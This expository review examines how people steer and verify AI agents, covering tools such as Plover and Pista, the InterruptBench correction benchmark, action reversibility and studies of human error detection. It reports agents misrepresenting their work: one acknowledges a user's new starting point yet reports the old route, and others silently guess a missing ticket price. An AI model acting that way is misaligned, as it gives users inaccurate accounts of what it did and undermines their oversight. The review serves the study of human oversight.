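Cₜ contains the steps that the agent has completed by time t, and Uₜ contains those still to come. A correction can change only the second part, so that

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ

The rule keeps the record of finished work intact, even when that work is wrong. If the agent has already filled in the wrong field, the planner has to add a step to fix it.

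The analyst can edit the remaining steps, type an instruction such as "select the second option instead", or draw on a screenshot. Drawing helps when a screen contains several similar menus that are hard to tell apart in words. All six people in a preliminary study found drawing more precise than language for pointing to a place. The analyst circles the correct field and can add a short label. Plover sends the planner the screenshot and the smallest rectangle around her marks. The planner then proposes as small a change as it can to the remaining steps. She sees the old and new plans side by side, and the agent continues once she approves.

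Plover also checks whether the agent is stuck by looking for repeated actions and comparing the last three screenshots. If the agent keeps repeating itself and the screen hardly changes, Plover marks the step as failed and proposes a different one, with a short reason. It requires both signs because an agent may have a good reason to retry an action, and a still screen may just mean a page is loading.

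To test the system, Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 computer tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. They first let the agent attempt them all alone, and it did not fully succeed on 26. They then reran those 26 with an expert, the paper's first author, who could correct the agent. With this help, the agent did better on 23 tasks and fully succeeded on 17 of those. The expert intervened an average of 2.04 times per task.

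| Result when the agent worked alone | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Failure with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The corrections were short. Typed instructions took less than 15 seconds, plan edits less than 20 and drawings less than 30.

### Would a second try have worked anyway?

Agents can behave differently each time they run, so some of the 26 tasks might have gone better on a second attempt even without help. Venkatesan and colleagues did not have the agent retry the tasks without help, so they cannot rule this out.

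Venkatesan and colleagues' first run suggests that retrying alone can fix some failures. All 38 tasks came from a list of earlier failures, yet the agent completed 12 of them without help. The setup may have differed from the earlier tests, which could account for part of this. If another unaided attempt had succeeded at the same rate, the agent would have completed about eight of the remaining 26 tasks. The true number would probably be lower, because the agent had already failed these tasks twice. It completed 17 with help, well above eight, so the help very likely did something, but the experiment can't show how much.

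It is also unclear how much of the help came from the expert. For three of the 17 full successes, the paper lists Plover's own response to a stuck agent as the only means of recovery. The expert also had an advantage over ordinary users, because she had helped build the system and knew that the agent had already failed at every task. Venkatesan and colleagues accept that their results are an upper limit on what users would achieve. They also warn that a visible plan may lead people to accept progress too readily.

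In four tasks, the agent began with a faulty plan and then repeated actions without making progress. Two of these were among the three tasks that the expert could not rescue. By the time she stepped in, there were errors in the plan, the completed steps and the state of the screen, and no single correction could fix them all. Four cases are very few, but they fit the claim that early mistakes spread. They also suggest that correcting the plan before the run may matter more than being able to intervene later.

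### Whether agents take the correction in

All these controls depend on the agent acting on what the user tells it. Zou and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with InterruptBench, which contains 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a language model rewrote the request so that it was incomplete, contained an error or included an unwanted condition, then wrote a later message that corrected the request. The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed this message to solve the task.

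They first let each agent carry out the faulty request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and delivered the message 60% of the way through. The agent kept everything it had done so far. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved after the message and, in brackets, the percentage it solved without one.

| Model | Adding a missing detail | Correcting an error | Dropping a condition |
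|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Every model made some use of the message, and most of the improvement came within about ten actions. The message seldom did harm. When it added a detail, each model failed no more than five tasks that it had solved without the message.

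In one failed run, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, elsewhere in Pittsburgh. The agent received the message but did not change the starting point on the map, so it reported times for the old route. A user who saw the agent acknowledge her correction might reasonably assume that the new answer reflected it, but she would have to check the route to be sure.

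The effect of several corrections in one run is harder to judge. In a version of the test with three messages of mixed types, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks, about ten percentage points below its lowest score with a single message. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second. The starting requests in this version were further from what the user wanted, so the number of messages may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

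Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still a bottleneck, but their experiment does not quite establish this because no agent received the complete and correct request at the start. Opus might have failed the other 45% of the tasks anyway because they were hard. The results do show that a correction halfway through is far better than none. The models date from 2025, and agents of late 2026 would probably score higher. The benchmark always supplied a correction, and it was always right, but a real user first has to notice that one is needed.

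### What the agent has already done

Even an agent that understands a correction perfectly may be unable to carry it out. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that what matters is whether the agent can take back its earlier actions. They divide actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the outside world unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Reading a file is an example.
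- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file that it has just created.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or send a correction after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. An example is deleting the only copy of some data.

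Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a shared folder and a minute later writes, "keep the survey responses". If the agent has already deleted the only copy, a better model, a clearer plan or more careful wording will not bring it back. More generally, Zhai and colleagues state that an agent's flexibility cannot exceed the reversibility of its actions. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it shows which actions should require the user's approval first and gives developers a reason to provide an undo command.

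An action's class can depend on its details. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi rate disclosure to outsiders as the most serious kind of action. Both views are reasonable, because a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go. The agent goes through its actions in order until it finds a compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. It then returns to the step before it, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it as far as it can, and replans from there. This keeps as much good work as possible without leaving the conflict in place.

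They compared this rule with other responses to corrections in 1,008 runs of tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. Each correction contradicted something the agent had already done. The tools were simulated, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Actions discarded | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the agent knew from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77 |
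| Return to just before the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 137 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 117 |
| Continue with the new request added | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110 |

The rule produced results about as good as a full restart and discarded far less work. But total steps fell by only about 9%, and the agent processed more text (the tokens in the last column) than with a restart. In the one run that the paper follows in detail, the correction arrived immediately after the conflicting action, so the agent had only one step to undo. The low average for discarded actions suggests that this was typical. If the user had noticed the problem ten steps later, the agent would have had more to undo.

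This table also includes an agent that had the right request from the start, a comparison InterruptBench lacks. That agent did better than any agent that learned of the request later, and it took about two-thirds as many steps. It is therefore better for users to state what they want beforehand when they can, and to steer during the run for what they could not have known or did not think of.

### Does steering give back the time saved?

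Advocates of post-hoc review object that users can't leave an agent alone if they have to correct it while it works. *AgentGUI*, a paper on an interface for long-running agents, favors steering but acknowledges that studying an agent's trace partly defeats the purpose of delegating.

A rough calculation shows when the objection holds. Steering saves time on average if

a < p × s

Here a is the attention a check takes from the user, p is the chance that it catches a mistake, and s is the time she saves by catching the mistake then rather than later. If one run in four goes wrong and catching the mistake early saves her an hour, watching a 30-minute run saves an expected 15 minutes. That is less than the 30 minutes she spends watching, so she should leave the agent alone. Spending two minutes reading its plan is worthwhile if it saves her an hour in more than one run in 30.

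The objection therefore applies strongly to constant watching but much less to the particular controls. Each of the expert's corrections in Plover took seconds, but that excludes the time she spent following the run and working out what was wrong. Users can edit a plan or approve an occasional action without watching in between, although the total time this takes still depends on how often the agent stops. As agents improve, p falls, which favors leaving them alone, but s may rise as their runs get longer because a mistake has more time to spread.

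A clearer display can also help people look up what an agent did. In the *AgentGUI* study, eight people answered questions about finished runs. They took 90 seconds per question with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard, and they answered more accurately. The study did not test whether people steer better, and the paper lists live steering by people as future work.

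*AgentGUI* also lets a second AI model do some of the steering. This automated manager turns the task into a list of criteria, checks the agent's files and trace against them, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test where small models had to produce 15 files from a patient's records, one such check raised a mid-sized model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the manager may have caught missing files but not wrong answers. The manager would also have to guess at anything the user had not specified, such as what a blank cell means.

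When a problem arises in work shared among several agents, the interface proposed in *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) pauses only the affected parts. If a flight arrives too late for an evening show, the agents planning the rest of the trip can continue while the user decides which booking to change. The design has not yet been tested in a user study.

Fatigue is a harder problem. Participants in He and colleagues' study checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired they began to accept results that merely looked plausible. Their sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, much less than some agent runs today. Steering that depends on the user's judgment at every turn may therefore become less reliable as the run goes on, even if each decision is quick.

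Venkatesan and colleagues accept that letting the agent work alone may be enough for short or routine tasks. But the objection also assumes that the user wants to hand over the whole task. The PhD students Feng and colleagues interviewed did not, because they got their ideas from doing part of the work themselves. Choosing papers and drawing connections are part of their research, and an agent that did these things to save them time would take over work they wanted to keep.

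## The case for doing both at every step

A reviewer sees the work only at the end, and a person who steers has to notice a problem before she can correct it. Some researchers think that letting the user take part in each decision as the agent makes it would help with both problems. The agent stops after each step, and the user either lets it continue or changes something first. She has to judge the step to make that choice, so she verifies and steers at the same time.

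The sales manager, for example, wouldn't need to suspect beforehand that blanks matter, because the agent would stop after dropping the row and show her that step.

Sabouri and colleagues make the strongest claim for this approach, based on their spreadsheet agent, Pista, which develops ideas from two tools published in 2024. In studies of all three tools, people felt much more in control, but their results hardly improved.

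### Assumptions that people can edit

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT. In 36 of their 301 prompts, the participants corrected an assumption the AI had made, which they often had to work out from the code first. They lost track of the AI's assumptions as the conversations grew longer, and asked for an undo button.

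The researchers then built two tools that showed the AI's assumptions as editable text. The phasewise tool worked through the whole task in three phases, listing the relevant columns with an assumption about each, then a plan, then the code. The stepwise tool divided the task into smaller goals. For each goal, it showed the assumptions, waited for the user to accept or change them, and ran the code before moving on. The baseline, a conversational tool, listed its assumptions but did not let users edit them, and it solved the entire task before they could respond.

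Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each tool. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that, without help, the AI failed each one in all ten attempts. For example, when asked for the five top-rated products by Nivea, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean the ratings column. Participants had 15 minutes to find and fix two such problems in each task.

Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools, and found it easier to verify the work and intervene. But they were no faster, and nearly everyone succeeded with every tool, partly because the researchers gave hints. When a participant declared a task finished while a problem remained, the researcher pointed it out. This happened 31 times in 108 tasks: 13 with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. These differences could easily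 be due to chance (p = 0.61), though advocates of participation would predict this order.

Even with the stepwise tool, people approved faulty work in about one in five tasks. One participant "felt less need for validation" at the end, after inspecting each step. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that participants perceived more control and that future work should measure how much control they actually had.

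They also suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task alone, then let users check and steer the work in detail. Many participants wanted to see a result before deciding what to change.

### A diagram that grows as the code runs

The second tool, *WaitGPT*, lets people follow an analysis as it happens. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT for data analysis. Seven hardly ever opened the code while ChatGPT was writing it, and did something else until it had finished. Most of them read at least some of the code afterwards, but found this hard work.

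WaitGPT replaces the code with a diagram that has a box for each table, operation and result. The system runs the code piece by piece and adds a box as each operation finishes. Small pictures of the tables move along the connecting lines and change size with the number of rows. In the paper's example, a lecturer merges a table of student profiles with a table of assignment scores and sees the number of rows fall. She opens the box for the merge, sets it to match students by ID and runs the code again, without needing the AI to rewrite the analysis.

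Twelve postgraduate students judged whether each of ten short analyses was correct, using WaitGPT's diagram for half of them and an ordinary display of the code for the other half. Six of the analyses contained a mistake. On those six, the students judged correctly in 24 of 36 cases with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it.

A single task accounts for that difference. The code sorted values stored as text, which five of six people noticed with the diagram and two of six noticed without it. In another task, the AI had to find the ten employees with the highest current salaries but failed to exclude people on leave. Four of six caught this with the diagram and five of six without it. A diagram of the operations has no box for an operation the AI left out. Ten of the 12 participants nevertheless reported more confidence in the results, and they found the work less demanding.

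### How Pista works

Sabouri and colleagues chose spreadsheets because an agent's decisions go straight into the user's file. A spreadsheet holds formulas and results in the same cells, whereas code is separate from the program it produces. The grid displays only the values, but the file's owner is responsible for the formulas too.

In a preliminary study for Pista, eight people used a simpler prototype to calculate what a food warehouse should reorder. They liked seeing the work in steps, but they also had complaints, which led to most of Pista's features.

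#### When it stops

People found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. Pista therefore stops in two situations:

- It has changed data or a calculation, for example by writing a formula or adding a column.
- It has made a choice that affects later steps, such as summarizing the data in a pivot table when it could have used formulas.

It bundles the routine operations behind such a change into one step. The sales manager's agent changed the data when it removed the incomplete row, so under this rule it should stop. But an agent that treated the removal as a routine part of calculating the total could put both in one step, and the manager would again have to spot the decision inside it.

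The manager has an earlier chance to catch the problem. Before Pista begins, it infers what she wants and lists decisions she may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. She can add, delete, reorder or rewrite the items. This list may be the most useful part of the system for a manager who hasn't thought about missing values.

#### One formula instead of 500 cells

At each stop, Pista explains what it did and why. It also displays the formula it used, the cells that the formula reads and the cells it fills. Sabouri and colleagues call this a semantic diff. Programmers use "diff" for a list of the differences between two versions of a file. An ordinary diff of a spreadsheet would list every changed cell, while a semantic diff describes the operation that changed them. It can be written as

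(f, R, W)

where f is the formula, R is the range it reads and W is the range it writes. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula and its explanation, and doesn't have to go through 500 highlighted cells.

The idea is that people think about operations, so an interface should present changes as operations. Sabouri and colleagues expect this approach to work elsewhere too. A coding agent could describe a change to a function or to a program's design, and a writing agent could describe what a revision does to the argument.

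A semantic diff is much quicker to read, but it can hide cases that a correct formula handles badly. Suppose the manager has 400 deals and the agent multiplies each deal's value by its probability. Excel treats a blank cell as zero in a multiplication, so any deal without a probability comes out as $0. She could approve the formula without seeing those rows. ColDeco's summary rows would expose them, so the two displays would work well together.

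#### Local edits, branches and suggestions

If the user disagrees with a step, she can type a correction that applies only to that step. Sometimes later steps depend on what she changed. Pista then creates a branch, a second version of the run that starts from her edit. If the original steps are s₁ to sₙ and she edits step k, the new branch is

(s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ, s′ₖ₊₁, …, s′ₘ)

Pista keeps the steps before k and regenerates everything after the edit. It also keeps the old branch, and the user can switch between the two branches in a small tree to compare the results. Pista can do this because it saves the state of the sheet at each step. Plover, by contrast, leaves completed steps as they are and adds new ones to repair them.

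Branching lets users try an edit safely, which addresses a worry from the preliminary study, but they still have to check what follows the edit. The tools built by Kazemitabaar and colleagues also had branches, and one participant still worried about having to "read everything every time" they made a small change.

Finally, Pista suggests questions and edits for each step, to help users who don't know what to scrutinize. A language model writes these suggestions, so it could miss a problem for the same reason the agent did.

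### The experiment with 16 people

Sabouri and colleagues then recruited 12 graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with Pista and one with a baseline, the same agent without Pista's features. The baseline changed the spreadsheet directly and summarized what it had done.

In one task, which was similar to the sales manager's, participants had to weight revenue by probabilities from another sheet, total it by priority and remove duplicates. In the other, they had to look up prices, summarize costs and color cells. Each task had five requirements, and a financial analyst confirmed that people could complete it in 15 minutes.

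| Average per session | Pista | Agent with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts sent | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

With five requirements per task, the difference in success is about a seventh of one requirement, and Sabouri and colleagues call the two rates comparable. The difference in issues found is roughly one extra issue in every three sessions, and they report no significance test for it. Their count also combines issues people noticed with issues the tool flagged. It doesn't show what share of the existing problems people found, so it is weak evidence that they checked better.

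The paper reports two different averages for the number of prompts people sent with Pista, 3.18 in the overview of the results and 2.19 in the discussion of steering, and doesn't explain the difference. The baseline average is 4.00 in both places. One of the Pista averages may leave out some kind of prompt, since the paper distinguishes ordinary prompts from local edits. Both are below the baseline, but only the 2.19 figure comes with a significance test.

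The prompts were also less than half as long, a significant difference. This makes sense, because a correction attached to a step doesn't have to describe the rest of the task. One participant had to spell out which columns to multiply and which blanks to skip when using the baseline, but could write "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7" in Pista. But a count of prompts leaves out the time people spent reading steps and clicking forward, so it doesn't show that they put in less effort overall.

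After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how often they mentioned a step, a reason for a change, a formula, an error, or a particular cell or value. By this count, explanations were significantly richer with Pista (p = 0.015). This is probably the study's most interesting result, but the count measures detail and doesn't test whether participants could apply what they had learned. Pista had also just shown them a written explanation of every formula, so they may have been repeating some of it.

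Participants rated Pista as more helpful and felt more in control with it. Twelve of the 16 felt more ownership of the spreadsheet. Participants also trusted the agent more. Sabouri and colleagues describe this as calibrated trust, because people had seen the evidence for each step.

But trust is calibrated only if it matches how often the output is right. Participants met about half of the requirements with either system, so there is little reason to think their higher trust in Pista was better calibrated. One participant said they trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which is very close to the remark from the stepwise study.

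### The argument that oversight requires participation

Sabouri and colleagues draw a general conclusion from these results. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user has to answer for the result.
2. The agent's decisions build on one another, and the result shows little trace of them.
3. An error that is easy to see at the step where it occurs is therefore hard to see in the result.
4. A reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from the result, while a participant can compare each decision with what she expected.
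5. Showing the reasoning afterward isn't enough, because people accept the output when checking it seems like too much work.
6. Meaningful oversight therefore requires "active participation in decisions as they are made", and better tools for review can't take its place.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is often true. For example, a formula that reads the wrong column is much easier to spot on its own than in a finished workbook. The third premise is less true of errors that take outside knowledge to spot, such as the fictional town on the CV.

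The fourth premise has some support. Several participants said that Pista's steps matched the way they would have done the task themselves, so departures from their own approach stood out. But this only works for people who already have a method in mind. Someone who has never calculated weighted revenue has no expectation to compare with the agent's decision.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Sabouri and colleagues support it with earlier experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when explanations made checking easy enough. That is a good reason to make checking easy, but it applies equally to a review at the end. Reviewing an agent's work step by step also takes effort, and people can click through steps without reading them.

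If oversight *requires* participation, no review tool can be good enough, however well designed. To establish such a strong claim, a study would at least have to compare participation with a good review tool. Sabouri and colleagues compared participation with a written summary. They report that participants caught errors they would have missed in a review, but this rests on what participants said they would have overlooked, not on a test with a good review tool.

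### Two changes at once

The comparison has another problem, which is that Pista's users saw the work earlier and also saw much more of it. There are four possible combinations, and the experiment covered two:

| | Summary only | Steps, formulas and branches |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees the work at the end** | The baseline | Not tested |
| **User sees the work as it happens** | Not tested | Pista |

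Let Y be any outcome, such as the number of issues found. The difference between Pista and the baseline is then the sum of two effects:

Y(during, full) − Y(end, summary) = [Y(end, full) − Y(end, summary)] + [Y(during, full) − Y(end, full)]

The first bracketed term is the benefit of showing people more, and the second is the benefit of letting them take part while the agent works. The experiment measured only their sum, but the conclusion is about the second term.

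Other studies suggest that the first can be large. With the post-task diagrams that Wu and colleagues tested, people judged runs better and recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without the diagrams, and 84% of the tools it had used, compared with 66%. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people also rated it easier to understand how an agent had reached its answer when they used HANSEL, the kind of review tool missing from the Pista experiment. The tasks were different, so the sizes of these effects can't be compared with Pista's, but the studies show that people can understand an agent's work without watching it happen.

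Better review alone may not be enough. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned review interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The missing comparison would be easy to set up. Pista could run to the end without pausing, then let users go through the same steps, with the same formulas, edits and branches. Because it saves the sheet at every step, they could still go back and change any step. If users did worse this way than with the pauses, the argument for participation would be much stronger.

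#### Which feature did the work?

Sabouri and colleagues tested all seven of Pista's features together. According to the logs, 15 of the 16 participants used branches, 10 used the explanations and 9 used the list of decisions. Only 6 used the display of formulas, although people may have read formulas without the system recording it.

Five participants said the list of decisions flagged problems they would otherwise have missed. This is some of the study's best evidence that Pista helped people catch errors. But the list appears before the agent starts, so the evidence supports asking people questions in advance at least as much as involving them in every step.

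For a later experiment, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026) built a Plan Mode for an agent in Excel. Before acting, the agent asks questions, writes a plan of up to seven steps and waits for the user to start it. The user can edit the plan or run only part of it. Twenty-four people each did two tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film from a large table, one with Plan Mode and one with the ordinary agent.

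Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and this led them to state more of their requirements before seeing its edits. With the ordinary agent, they stated about 41% of their requirements only after seeing edits, compared with 14% with Plan Mode. But the number of distinct requirements was about the same either way, and the finished workbooks were similar. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether Plan Mode prevents mistakes.

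#### Short tasks and older agents

Task length matters too. Sabouri and colleagues argue that mistakes compound over long runs, but they tested Pista on 15-minute tasks in a private spreadsheet, where correcting a mistake late causes little trouble. Pista might have a greater advantage in longer tasks, but the additional pauses could cancel out the benefit. Sabouri and colleagues accept that longer and more open-ended tasks remain an open question.

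Agents have also improved. The Pista paper (April 2026) cites success rates of 44–70% for spreadsheet agents on realistic tasks. According to *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), agents are now nearly perfect at standard calculations such as bond pricing. They produce complete workbooks with live formulas, nearly all of which include a sheet of automatic checks. Users who inspect every formula will therefore find fewer mistakes than they would have a year ago. But a correct formula can still calculate something the user didn't want, so the decisions most worth stopping for are those that depend on the user's intentions.

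### Understanding and ownership as goals

Sabouri and colleagues reply that participants, besides verifying, thought differently about the task, the agent and their own role. On this view, judging Pista mainly by how many requirements people met would be a mistake, because understanding and owning the work matter in themselves.

Verifying and steering at every step can help users understand the work. Suppose the sales manager has to present the forecast to the board, and someone asks how she treated the unassessed deals. If she can't answer, she isn't really in a position to take responsibility for the number, even if it is correct. She will also find it harder to adapt the workbook next quarter. One participant said that Pista let them "learn what [they]'re actually doing a bit more", which an agent that only returns a finished sheet does not do.

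The experiment supports this part of the reply fairly well. People who used Pista could give a fuller account of what had happened, and correct the agent in fewer words, than people whose agent only reported back. There was no sign that their spreadsheets were worse. For someone who has to explain her work, that may be reason enough to use a tool like Pista. But the diagrams that Wu and colleagues tested also improved people's understanding, so the results don't show that she has to be present during the run.

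A sense of ownership may differ from understanding, because it seems to come from making choices. A person can study a finished spreadsheet until she understands every cell and still feel that it is the agent's work. One participant described reviewing each action as a way to "put my mental model in".

That feeling seems to require very little participation. In the Plan Mode experiment, only two of the 24 participants edited the plan directly, yet 14 spoke well of being able to change it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that it is valuable even if it doesn't improve the result.

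People's answers about such feelings also depend on how researchers ask. When Kumar and colleagues asked participants to compare the two modes, participants generally preferred Plan Mode. When asked about each workbook separately, 16 felt creatively responsible for the one they made with Plan Mode and 14 for the other, so the difference almost disappeared. Sabouri and colleagues' finding that 12 of 16 people felt more ownership with Pista also comes from a comparison, so it may overstate how differently people felt about the two spreadsheets.

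Users enjoy feeling that they own their work, but the people who rely on a user's forecast need it to be right. They benefit if ownership makes her check the forecast more carefully, but they may be worse off if it makes her feel that she has already checked it, as it seems to have done for a participant in each of the two studies.

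## Does seeing the agent's process help people find its errors?

Post-hoc review and steering both depend on people noticing where an agent went wrong when they can see how it worked. HANSEL replays the pages an agent used, Plover keeps its plan visible, and Pista stops to show each formula. These displays don't help a user who sees an error but doesn't recognize it.

Researchers studied this problem before agents were common, using simpler AI systems that gave advice and explained it.

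### Explanations of AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. On those meals, people who saw the suggestion and reasons straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI. The explanations didn't prevent the wrong advice from making people much less accurate.

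The researchers also tried three ways of making people think first: some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to ask for it. With these designs, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, much better than 8% but still well below 49%. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse on these meals.

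Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip an explanation when checking it takes too much effort. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where following a line is far easier than solving the puzzle. Directions in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. In the version that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

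So showing people the process can work, provided that checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. In a maze, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Most office work lacks this kind of proof, because an agent can take a series of sensible steps and still return the wrong number.

### Plans that look right

Users often see an agent's plan before any other part of its process. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In a simulation, 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent's initial plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

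In one task, the user wanted to make two currency trades. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could not change the plan or the actions.

| Task | Experts' rating of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
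|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost unrelated to the plan's quality. Across all four groups, trust matched the plan's quality in 3–27% of cases when the plan was flawed and in 75–97% when it was sound, mainly because people trusted nearly every plan.

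The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because they were asked about the outcome, and the credit card plan usually led to a correct one despite its flaws. The currency plan is the clearest failure, since it never worked and nine in ten people trusted it. After seeing the result, 48% of them correctly distrusted it. The Japan trip plan was faultless, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people could have judged the plan correctly and still ended up with the wrong trip.

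Letting participants edit the plans didn't help much. It raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the ratings of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Letting participants correct individual actions helped more on the Japan trip, where it raised the share who finished with a correct result from about 5% to 23%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Current agents write much better plans, so flawed plans are rarer, but there is no reason to think they are easier to recognize.

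### An ordinary trace and the aquarium passes

A full trace might help people find errors better than a plan does, because it contains much more information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. The trace showed the plan, every action with a stated reason, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

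Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the following results wrong:

- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart;
- five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers;
- ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

The aquarium task sounds simple. A family with two adults, a 5-year-old and a 2-year-old plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. How much would they save with annual passes? If a, y and t are the prices of a day ticket for an adult, the older child and the younger child, and m is the price of the passes, the saving is

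S = 4(2a + y + t) − m

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. The formula multiplies any error in that estimate by four, so a guess that is $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high, and nothing about the final figure looks odd. Only three of the six participants noticed the guess, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants realized this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. Users couldn't have learned from any trace which price was correct, because it depended on when the family would go.

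The trace contained evidence of the guess, but participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer and looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. Others saw a warning sign and ignored it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter views of a finished run:

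- The flowchart view shows the agent's main actions as boxes in sequence.
- The citation view is a short written justification of the answer. Underlined phrases open the screenshots that support them.
- The specification view lists what must be true for the answer to be right, and what the agent assumed along the way.

All three led to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and people could still open the full trace. Twelve participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, used each view to judge three outputs, two of which were wrong.

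| View | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each view also had its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the errors were to find. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for some tasks but not others. The ranking is therefore only a hypothesis for further research, but participants' comments help to explain it.

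People who wrongly approved an output most often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they might have followed a similar process. People found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which displayed the process most prominently.

Participants still wanted to know how the agent had reached its answer. Some found the specification view disconnected from the run, and participants returned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Returning to the trace may partly explain why they were slower with the specification view, and perhaps also why they caught more errors.

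### Why a reasonable process reassures people

It isn't foolish to trust an answer more because the agent went about the task sensibly. The question is how much more, and the answer depends on how often a wrong run also looks sensible. In terms of odds,

odds(right, given that it looks reasonable) = odds(right) × P(looks reasonable | right) / P(looks reasonable | wrong)

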